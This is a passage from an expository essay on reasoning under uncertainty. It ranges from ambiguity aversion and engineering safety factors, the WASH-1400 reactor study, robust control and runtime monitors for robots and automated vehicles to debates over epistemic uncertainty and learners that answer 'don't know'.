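for every b. A person who is free to choose her colour can therefore turn the unknown odds into the same 1/3 that red offers, so she has no reason to pay extra for red. The obvious answer is that once the coin has landed, she holds a bet on black or a bet on yellow, and the odds are unknown again. Whether the coin helps depends on whether she considers the worst case before or after tossing it.

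Many experiments pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision. If a subject bets on one colour in one question and on the other colour in the next, that random draw can act like Raiffa's coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* suggests that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treated all their choices as a single problem, which can make them look neutral to ambiguity. Wu and colleagues paid subjects this way, so they may have underestimated aversion to unknown odds.

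Applying Raiffa's argument to machines can make them harder to test and predict. Simeone notes that the best robust policy may be random, so a robot that follows it could act differently in two identical situations.

The maxmin rule can justify the choices of Ellsberg's subjects, but many people avoid unknown odds even when maxmin recommends accepting them. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans, in which 55% preferred a bet with known odds to a bet with unknown odds that always had the larger chance of winning. Such a pair of bets can be made with an urn of red and blue balls. Suppose you draw a ball, put it back and draw again. The chance that the colours match is 52% if the urn is 60% red, and it is at least 50% for any mixture, so betting on a match is better than a bet with a known 49% chance. Maxmin, the smooth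 model and expected utility all recommend betting on a match. The experiment's design suggests that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the subjects' choices. Their dislike of unknown odds was therefore not a precaution against a worse result, so it doesn't support maxmin, which is meant as such a precaution.

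## How engineers design for uncertainty with margins and fallbacks

An engineer designing a bridge rarely knows the heaviest load it will carry or exactly how strong its steel will be. She can leave a margin between the load the bridge can bear and the load it will probably face, so that it stands even if her estimates are wrong. In a machine that takes actions, she can also include a simpler system that takes over when the main one fails. This approach resembles worst-case choice over a credal set, but most of her limits are on physical quantities such as loads and distances, which are easier to check than probabilities.

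### Safety factors and failure probabilities

A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the load engineers expect it to bear. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) traces the term to at least 1858 and mentions a German railway engineer who, in the 1860s, recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

Take a steel rod with a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100. Suppose that strength and load vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 20 and 15. The spare strength then has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of

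$$\sqrt{20^2+15^2}=25$$

The rod breaks if the spare strength falls below zero, which is four standard deviations below the mean.

| Mean strength | Mean load | Standard deviations | Safety factor | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20 and 15 | 2 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 and 30 | 2 | 2 in 100 |
| 150 | 100 | 10 and 7.5 | 1.5 | 3 in 100,000 |

The top two rods have the same safety factor, but one is about 700 times as likely to fail as the other. The rod with a factor of only 1.5 is as safe as the safer of those two. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* therefore argues that a single safety factor has engineering significance only as a rough summary of a distribution, and that the probability of failure should replace it.

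However, the figure of 3 in 100,000 depends on normal tails, and fatter tails are hard to detect from ordinary amounts of data. If the spare strength follows a fatter-tailed distribution (Student's t with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation), the probability of failure is about 180 in 100,000. Hansson considers this a major reason engineers use safety factors even for ordinary variation in loads and materials, which they would in theory prefer to handle with probabilities.

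Safety factors also guard against wrong theories of how parts fail, unforeseen kinds of failure, and human error. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the designer of the first rod made a mistake that halves its mean strength to 100. With that mistake, the rod would fail half the time. The chance of the mistake therefore adds 50 in 100,000 to the original risk of 3 in 100,000, so most of the risk now comes from an error that the first calculation left out. With a safety factor of 3 and the same spreads, the same mistake would leave a mean strength of 150, and the rod would fail about 2% of the time instead of half.

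A defender of probabilistic design can reply that the 1 in 1,000 belongs in the calculation. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that a Bayesian analysis should in principle be able to cover every uncertainty, although engineers still rely on other safety concepts. But somebody has to estimate the 1 in 1,000, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for its own chance of being wrong.

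Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved, and that the money would save more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result could then be disastrous. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which are cheap compared with a ship. But any calculation might be wrong, so the argument doesn't settle how much to spend on further precautions.

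In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) recommend keeping both probabilistic design and safety factors. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves. But in most applications it can't provide an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

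Building codes combine target failure probabilities with safety factors. The Eurocode's target for ordinary buildings is a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years, with stricter targets where a collapse would do more harm. Designers usually multiply loads and divide strengths by partial safety factors instead of calculating this probability. The factors are calibrated so that typical structures come near the target. Schweckendiek and Kanning warn that factors calibrated on standard structures may not suit flood defences, where one failure can flood a large area. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard such rules as methods for reaching decisions, not as criteria for which decisions are right. On that view, an engineer can insist on a factor of 2 without believing that 1.9 is unsafe.

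### Fault trees and the reactor safety study

A nuclear reactor has too many parts for one safety factor to cover. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, which estimated the probability and consequences of serious reactor accidents. No commercial reactor of the kind studied had suffered a core melt, so the team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, built its estimate from the failure rates of components.

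It used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and traces the possible consequences. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. When several things must all go wrong to cause the failure, the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. When any one of them is enough, she uses an "or" gate and adds their probabilities to get an approximate total.

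Backup systems look very effective because the failure probabilities of independent systems multiply. If three independent safety systems each fail once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million. But suppose that in 1% of the cases where one system fails, the cause (a fire, say) also disables the other two. These shared causes alone would make all three fail about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as independent failures would.

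The commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but much of its execution poor. Their clearest example is the chance that three neighbouring control rods fail to enter the reactor. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the probability of a triple failure is 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 brings down all three, it is 10⁻⁶. WASH-1400 took the geometric mean of the two:

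$$\sqrt{10^{-12}\times 10^{-6}}=10^{-9}$$

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures gives roughly 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times higher than the procedure's result. Lewis and colleagues preferred to report bounds when the data don't support a single number, as long as the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

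A whole shutdown system had failed at least once, at a German reactor where operators found it inoperable during a test. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. If monthly tests leave a failure undetected for two weeks on average, the chance that the system is out of order when needed is about 6 in 100,000, which is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty was too small. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the average was probably too high by a factor of 12 and the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

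Fault trees also leave out whatever the analysts don't think of. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken rules on keeping the cables of backup systems apart. Operators improvised and shut the reactor down safely, but nobody reading WASH-1400 would have learned that fire was an important cause of accidents. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no such analysis can be complete in a mathematical sense. They disagreed about how much this mattered. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a risk far below the limit already set by experience. (Showing a very low failure rate by testing has difficulties of its own.)

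An appendix to WASH-1400 calculated how close the fire had come to disaster. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the study assumed that they failed at random with that average lifetime. This gave a 63% probability that they would fail sooner than they did. The 63% was a guess, because the model ignored how the valves worked. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and repeated use had emptied it. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same method, a car that has just run 250 miles on a full tank would have about one chance in seven of running 500 on the next.

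The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the review and said it did not consider the study's figure for overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, and told its staff they could use the estimates to compare designs but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. This distinction soon proved useful. WASH-1400 had ranked small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither research nor regulation reflected this. All three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement.

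### Combining measurements with judgement

Lewis and colleagues also complained that WASH-1400 didn't clearly label which of its numbers came from experiments and which from opinion. Measurement scientists have a standard procedure for combining the two, set out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which the International Organization for Standardization published in 1993 on behalf of seven international bodies.

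The GUM calls an uncertainty Type A if someone evaluated it statistically from repeated observations, and Type B if it comes from anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. Both kinds take the form of a standard deviation. If a result y is calculated from independent inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the combined standard uncertainty is

$$u(y)=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2u(x_i)^2}$$

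where each derivative gives how strongly the result responds to that input.

Suppose a delivery robot's range sensor takes ten readings of a wall, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The Type A uncertainty of their average is 3/√10, or 0.95 cm. The manufacturer states that the sensor also has a fixed offset of at most 3 cm in either direction. If every offset in that range is equally plausible, its standard deviation is 3/√3, or 1.73 cm. The combined uncertainty is

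$$\sqrt{0.95^2+1.73^2}\approx 2.0\text{ cm}$$

and doubling it gives an interval of about 4 cm either side, which the GUM treats as having roughly 95% probability under suitable conditions. With 1,000 readings, the Type A part almost disappears but the total is still 1.7 cm, because more readings from the same sensor can't reveal its offset.

Type B figures are degrees of belief, so the GUM is partly Bayesian in spirit. It defends them by noting that statistical estimates from small samples can also be unreliable. With ten readings, the estimated uncertainty of the average is uncertain by about 24%. A combined figure doesn't show how much of it came from measurement and how much from judgment, so the GUM asks for a record of every component. It also warns that the result doesn't allow for blunders, such as a misrecorded reading.

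### Control that tolerates a wrong model

A controller acts on its measurements using a model of the machine or process it controls, called the plant. A small error in that model can make the controller's corrections do harm. Robust control, which engineers developed largely from the late 1970s, aims to keep the system stable for every version of the plant within a stated bound.

For example, suppose the robot has drifted x centimetres off its line. At each step, the controller orders a correction of g times the error, and the wheels deliver b times the correction ordered. The error after one step is

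$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-gb)\,x$$

The model has b = 1, but the engineers believe only that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the tyres and the ground. With g = 1.5, the error halves at each step if the model is right. If b is 1.5, each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.25 times as large on the other side, so the robot is more than nine times as far off after ten steps. With g = 1, the error at least halves at each step for every b in the range, and the engineers don't need probabilities for b to know this.

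Tolerating a wider range makes the robot slower to correct itself. If b could be as high as 3, g would have to stay below 2/3, and at least a third of the error would remain after each step even when the model is exactly right.

Controllers that optimize average performance can have almost no margin for error in their models. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, a 1978 paper by the control theorist John Doyle, examined LQG, a standard design that optimizes average performance under an assumed model with random noise. The paper's entire abstract was "There are none." Because no minimum margin is guaranteed, a controller can be optimal on average under its model and still become unstable when the real system differs from that model only slightly.

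The robust design also makes its assumption about b easier to check. With g = 1, the error should at least halve at every step. If it repeatedly shrinks by less than that, and sensor error and bumps in the path can't explain the shortfall, b is outside the range the engineers designed for. The robot can detect this and switch to a safe fallback, if it has one, without identifying the cause.

### Monitor, boundary and fallback

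A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go, without estimating the probability that the driver is asleep. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to controllers that are too complicated to verify. A monitor watches the system and, when a switching condition holds, hands control to a simpler fallback that engineers have already verified. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes such a design. Its examples include the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

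Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, use the term "viability domain" for an operating region where a system stays safe. Protection systems in nuclear plants, for instance, enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of tracking the core in detail. A guard that enforces such limits can compensate for a component that engineers can prove very little about, such as a neural network.

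Suppose a neural network drives the delivery robot at up to 2 metres per second. A separate monitor reads the range sensor every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback is to brake in a straight line. In tests, the engineers have established that the brakes act within 0.2 seconds and then slow the robot by at least 2 m/s². They allow 0.2 metres for sensor error and another 0.2 to spare. If v is the highest speed the robot could reach before the next reading, the network may keep control only if the measured distance to the nearest object ahead is at least

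$$d=0.3v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 2}+0.4$$

At 2 m/s, the monitor triggers the brakes when the measured distance falls below 2 metres. Suppose the sensor reads 2.1 metres, so the network keeps control. The next reading is 1.9 metres, and the monitor triggers the brakes. The true distance could be as little as 1.7 metres. The robot travels 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre while braking, so it stops with at least 0.3 metres left.

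The network may give the object a 0.005 probability of being a person. This is below the 1/101 threshold at which an expected-utility robot would stop, so the network would proceed. The monitor brakes anyway, because its condition doesn't depend on what the object is. If it used the network's probability instead, a single network error would make both the network and the monitor fail, which is a common-cause failure. The monitor doesn't detect whether the network is guessing, but it prevents a bad guess from causing this kind of collision.

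The boundary needs another term because people move. If someone could walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s while it stops, the required distance for a robot travelling at 2 m/s rises to about 4 metres. To allow for the person behind the hedge, the monitor can treat the edge of the sensor's view as an obstacle, which requires no prior for how often people stand there. If the robot can see only 1.5 metres past the hedge, it has to slow to about 0.5 m/s.

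### Standards for automated vehicles

Carmakers have to design for uncertainty because nobody can list every hazard on public roads. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise even when every part works as designed, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). For example, a camera system might fail to recognize a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Developers are supposed to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

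Statistics offers a rough way to judge how complete a search for hazards is. I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, showed in 1953 that the chance of meeting something new is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 10,000 test trips produced 20 kinds of hazard that each occurred once, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is about 20 in 10,000. This estimate doesn't identify the new hazard, and it applies only to trips like those in the test.

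Makers also state an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they designed the system, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this domain, together with SOTIF, as the automotive version of a viability domain. A car can easily check some limits of the operational design domain, such as its speed or its position on a map. Other limits, such as "no heavy fog", require the car to recognize conditions that may be impairing its sensors.

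The fallback is usually to stop. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 3 the system may prompt a person to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 it must be able to reach this condition itself. UN Regulation 157 sets rules for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When such a system reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the prompt. The car then slows down with its hazard lights on, generally at no more than 4 m/s².

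At 130 km/h, the highest speed that the amended regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. The system must therefore detect that it is approaching its limits while it can still drive competently for that distance. In a severe failure or an imminent collision, it may have to act immediately. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for makers to give a structured argument that their product is safe and to take measurements in use that would expose false assumptions in that argument.

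### Costs, wrong bounds and missing fallbacks

Safety margins require trade-offs. In *Safety Factors*, Hansson compares engineering structures to trees, which resist storms better if they have spare strength but may lose the competition for light to taller, thinner trees. Aircraft designers generally use a safety factor of only 1.5 over the highest load they expect in service, because a heavier structure would reduce how much the aircraft could carry.

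The delivery robot's monitor has a price too, because a range sensor can't distinguish a child from an empty cardboard box. Suppose that one crossing in 100 has a harmless object on it, which the network would correctly pass, and one in 1,000 has a person. A completed crossing is worth 1 and hitting a person costs 100, as before. Unnecessary stops then cost 0.01 per crossing. If the network misses a share m of the people, the monitor saves

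$$0.001\times m\times 100=0.1m$$

so it pays for itself only if the network misses more than one person in ten. Someone who knows the miss rate can make this comparison and may reasonably remove the monitor, or more likely decide that 100 is too low a price for hitting someone. The case for the monitor is strongest when nobody has a trustworthy figure for m.

Engineers also have to judge where the bounds lie. If ice halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s², it could still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reaches a stationary object, even though the monitor worked correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby report that modern aircraft accidents involving such systems have come from missing or mistaken safety requirements, not from failures to verify that a system met them. They cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A bound on braking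 is still easier to test than a probability of unknown hazards, because engineers can measure how the robot brakes on ice.

Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback must be able to fly and land. A car that stops in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. A fallback can also cause harm itself, as when a driverless car in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. If no fallback works from every state, the monitor has to switch to one while it will still work, which sometimes means not setting out at all.

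Many AI systems have no obvious boundary to monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national safety frameworks for advanced AI and found that they mostly relied on adversarial testing and on further training of the same model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They recommend independent guards, but acknowledge that the makers of a general-purpose model usually don't know where others will use it. A program that answers medical questions can always fall back on referring the patient to a doctor, but no range sensor can detect a false answer. Unless something independent can check the answer, the decision to refer the patient depends on the program's own estimate of whether it is right.

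## Whether a learner can recognise its own guesses

A medical program without an independent check has to decide when to refer a patient to a doctor. One common method is to check whether several models that fit the same data give the same prediction. Mathematicians have worked out what this and other methods can guarantee, and the guarantees depend heavily on which assumptions about the world are allowed.

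### Entropy and disagreement

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p, it is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and nothing when p is 0 or 1. Suppose that several models have weights wᵢ and give the event probabilities pᵢ, with a weighted average of p̄. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

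$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\sum_i w_iH(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}}=\text{epistemic}$$

| Probabilities from two equally weighted models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The difference is also how much one outcome would reveal, on average, about which model is right. If one model gives heads a probability of 0 and the other gives it 1, a single toss shows which is right. The difference is 0.28 bits for the untested coin with a flat prior and 0.0004 bits for the tested coin, so it distinguishes the two coins, as the variance split did.

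The measure compares the models only with each other, so it can miss errors they share, as the last row of the table shows. If both models learned from daylight pictures and both give "clear" a probability of 0.9 at night, the difference is 0, however wrong they are. The agent that tossed a fair coin until it was certain of a 0.4 chance of heads would also score practically 0.

### The dispute over what the measure captures

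Machine-learning researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", a much-cited definition from Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal (2017). Aleatoric uncertainty is then whatever remains. Since 2024, several papers have criticised both this definition and how epistemic uncertainty is measured.

One complaint is that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean different things. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always landing heads or always landing tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, the learner has the maximum amount. If it depends on how many models still fit the data, the learner has almost none, since only two do. A third group of researchers measures how far a new case lies from the training data,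 which the example doesn't give enough information to calculate. Someone about to bet on this coin should care about the disagreement, because one free toss would tell her which side to back.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a learner fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some researchers call the leftover error aleatoric, because more data won't remove it as long as the learner uses only straight lines. Others call it epistemic, because a more flexible model would remove it. In practice, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty may also carry nearly the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and others in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods.

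*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that one can ask how much of a prediction's uncertainty new data would remove, but argues that the entropy difference only estimates this, sometimes badly. Enough tosses of the untested coin would cut the entropy of the prediction from 1 bit to 0 if the coin has two heads, but would not cut it at all if the coin is fair. The figure of 0.28 bits is an average of such reductions under the flat prior, so its accuracy depends on that prior.

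The paper instead starts from the decision, defining an agent's uncertainty as the loss it expects from its best available action. The reducible part is how far that expected loss would fall after new data from a stated source. If the loss is squared error, this uncertainty is the variance, and if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, it is entropy. The delivery robot's two models put the chance of a person at 0.002 and 0.008. The entropy difference is about 0.001 bits, but the decision-based value of learning which model is right is zero, because the robot would proceed under either. The paper adds that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that judging this requires a comparison with something outside the model.

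### Errors that every model shares

Suppose ten networks all predict a distance of 10 metres when the true distance is either 9 or 11, depending on a detail in the image that none of them uses. Each network learns that its errors have a variance of 1 and reports this as noise. Because the networks agree, the measure attributes all of their uncertainty to chance, even though using the detail would remove it.

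Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, produced this effect with artificial data that followed a rapidly oscillating curve on one side, with almost no noise. An ensemble of networks smoothed over the oscillations, even though they lay well inside the training data. It estimated far more noise than there was, and its members hardly disagreed.

Jiménez and colleagues also point out that the members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting points. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show how much the predictions would change if different data had been collected. To measure this, the researchers generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more than they did within an ordinary ensemble, and the other methods tested also underestimated the variation. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty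 as lower bounds.

### Ignorance that more data can't remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) goes further with a proof. In essence, its central example is a learner whose data all come from one fair coin, but who must predict a second coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The learner gives heads on the second coin a probability of 0.5. By the entropy measure, the learner has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty, because anyone who knew which kind of coin it was could predict every toss.

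A billion more tosses of the first coin would leave the figure at 1 bit, while a single toss of the second would reduce it to 0. All of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic according to the formula, but none of it is according to the definition, which counts only what more training data would remove.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. If a system combines both kinds of ignorance in one figure, its owner can't tell from that figure whether to collect more data or different data. The example is also more realistic than it looks, because if one toss in a million comes from the second coin, a learner with 1,000 tosses has a 99.9% chance of having none from that coin.

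New data can even increase the measure, in a way that resembles dilation. If both hidden coins are fair and someone reveals only whether they match, anyone who saw the first coin would then know the second. The measure rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the probability of heads on the second coin is still 0.5.

In Young's example the formula gives the right figure because the learner considers both kinds of coin, which an ensemble may not do. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a simulated version in which the second coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, so the correct figure is 0.53 bits. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end. The best single prediction is 0.5, and training pushed every network towards it until their predictions agreed. That shared prediction was also calibrated, so a calibration test would not have revealed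 the problem.

Ensembles can also overstate ignorance. In another experiment, Young trained linear models with 60 adjustable weights on 20 data points, which leaves many ways to fit the data perfectly. The models' disagreement depended on the size of their random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the variance of their predictions, even when the data stay the same. So the lower bounds that Jiménez and colleagues recommend may be too high.

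### A defence of the distinction

Defenders of the distinction can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data, not necessarily more of the same kind. Young accepts that most researchers would say this if asked, but observes that many programs respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available experiments could reduce, and they count a question to the user as an experiment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a film came out, and the answer depends on whether she means the British or the American release. If the two are equally likely and the chatbot knows both dates, it has 1 bit of uncertainty, which it could remove by asking which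 release she means. That uncertainty is epistemic if the chatbot can ask and aleatoric if it must answer at once.

The entropy measure has also worked in practice for choosing which examples to label next. In experiments reported in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, it chose better examples than total entropy did, even though it was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. The paper suggests that it does better at estimating what can be learned from the next observation. Kirchhof and colleagues also think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful for this purpose, provided authors define them.

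This defence changes what the words mean, because ignorance now depends on a list of possible observations and on a model of what each would show. I don't think it rescues the old definition or gives a reason to drop the words.

### Learners that may reply "don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a framework, usually shortened to KWIK, for studying how hard learning becomes when wrong answers are forbidden. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, and an adversary picks which one is true and chooses the questions. The learner either answers or replies "don't know", and after a "don't know" it observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives must be accurate to within ε. The number of "don't know" replies must also stay below a bound that doesn't depend on which questions the adversary asks.

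One example in the KWIK paper shows why this helps an agent that explores. The agent can take several routes, and the cost of each depends on unknown weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and finds weights that fit what it has seen. With those weights, the top route would cost 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never learns that the top route actually costs 12. Other weights fit the same data but give the top route a different cost. A KWIK learner checks for this, treats the cost as unknown, and tries the route.

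For a finite class without noise, the learner can work by elimination. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations so far, answers when they all agree, and otherwise replies "don't know". Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. With three customers, Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose that Ann is the instigator and Bob the peacemaker:

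| Customers present | Remaining hypotheses that predict a fight | Reply | Result | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 2 of 6 | Don't know | No fight | 4 |
| Ann and Cat | 2 of 4 | Don't know | Fight | 2 |
| Bob and Cat | 0 of 2 | No fight | No fight | 2 |
| Ann | 1 of 2 | Don't know | Fight | 1 |

On the third night the learner answers correctly without knowing whether Ann or Cat is the instigator, because both remaining hypotheses predict the same outcome. Every "don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a class of |H| hypotheses allows at most |H| − 1 such replies, which is five here. With 100 customers the limit is 9,899, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ groups that could turn up.

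Noise raises the price. To state a coin's chance of heads to within ε, the method that Li and colleagues describe replies "don't know" for the first

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses. That is 738 tosses for an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence.

### When certainty costs too much

Some easy problems become impractical under these rules. Suppose exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible n-digit binary codes opens a lock, and the learner must predict whether each code it sees will work. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that a learner that may never be wrong can need to answer "don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is over a million for 20 digits. If the learner may make one mistake, it never has to answer "don't know", because it can predict "no" until a code works, and that mistake reveals the answer. *The Utility of Abstaining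 in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" for this reason.

Sayedi and colleagues work out the trade-off for any finite class. With a million hypotheses, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Most "don't know" replies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | About 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | About 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

A simple version that allows one mistake shows where the savings come from. When at least 1,000 hypotheses support each answer, the learner replies "don't know", and the correct answer then removes at least 1,000 of them, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Otherwise the learner goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive. From then on the learner answers only when all the survivors agree, which leads to fewer than 1,000 further "don't know" replies. The learner therefore says "don't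 know" at most 2,000 times, and adjusting the cut-off along the way reduces this limit to about 1,414.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious the mistake is. For a quiz program, giving one wrong answer to avoid asking a million questions is an excellent trade. But if the rare code stands for a person on the path, the learner's one mistake is to hit someone.

The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the learner's hypothesis class. Suppose that fights in the bar happen only when Ann and Cat meet without Bob. The first three nights go as before, but nothing happens when Ann comes alone. The only hypothesis left has Cat as the instigator and Bob as the peacemaker, so the learner wrongly predicts a fight when Cat comes alone. Under the original rules it observes results only after a "don't know", so it never discovers the mistake. The rules even force this kind of error,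 because the limit on "don't know" replies applies whether or not the true rule is in the class.

Li and colleagues left that case open. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the assumption, but guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the best rule in its class. Bayesian methods have the same difficulty. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) shows that a Bayesian predictor can serve as a KWIK learner with bounds as good as any known at the time, but only if the prior gives the true process some weight.

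### Guarantees for the answers a learner chooses to give

Real questions seldom come from an adversary. If they are independent draws from one process, elimination becomes much cheaper. The learner still replies "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times in m questions, and the probability of that reply can only fall as hypotheses disappear. Its probability at the m-th question is therefore no higher than the average over the first m:

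$$\Pr(\text{don't know at question } m)\;\le\;\frac{|H|-1}{m}$$

In the bar with three customers, this is at most 1% by the 500th night, and the learner is still never wrong.

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this kind of learner in 2010 under the name selective classification, in which a system chooses which cases to answer. They found that if the class of hypotheses is infinite, the learner may still have to decline every new case to guarantee perfect accuracy. Suppose the hypotheses are all the ways to divide a plane with a straight line, every input lies on a circle, and every input so far has had the same label. A line can always separate one new point on the circle from all the old ones. The new point could therefore have either label, so the learner can't safely label it, however many examples it has seen.

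Most designers of practical systems settle for a low error rate. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv described a method that uses fresh labelled cases to set a confidence threshold for a trained network and bound the error rate among answers whose confidence is above it. If 5 of 1,000 such answers are wrong in the test, the designers can be 95% confident that the error rate among such answers is below about 1.05%. If they choose the best of ten thresholds after seeing the results, they need 99.5% confidence for each one to keep 95% confidence overall, and the bound rises to about 1.4%.

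This guarantee doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, but it does require future cases to come from the same process as the test cases. Like the coverage of conformal prediction, it holds only on average.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learner could guard against new conditions by checking whether each input resembles its training data, a method called out-of-distribution detection. This would solve the problem of Young's second coin, even though the ensemble's members all agree about that coin, because no training example involves it.

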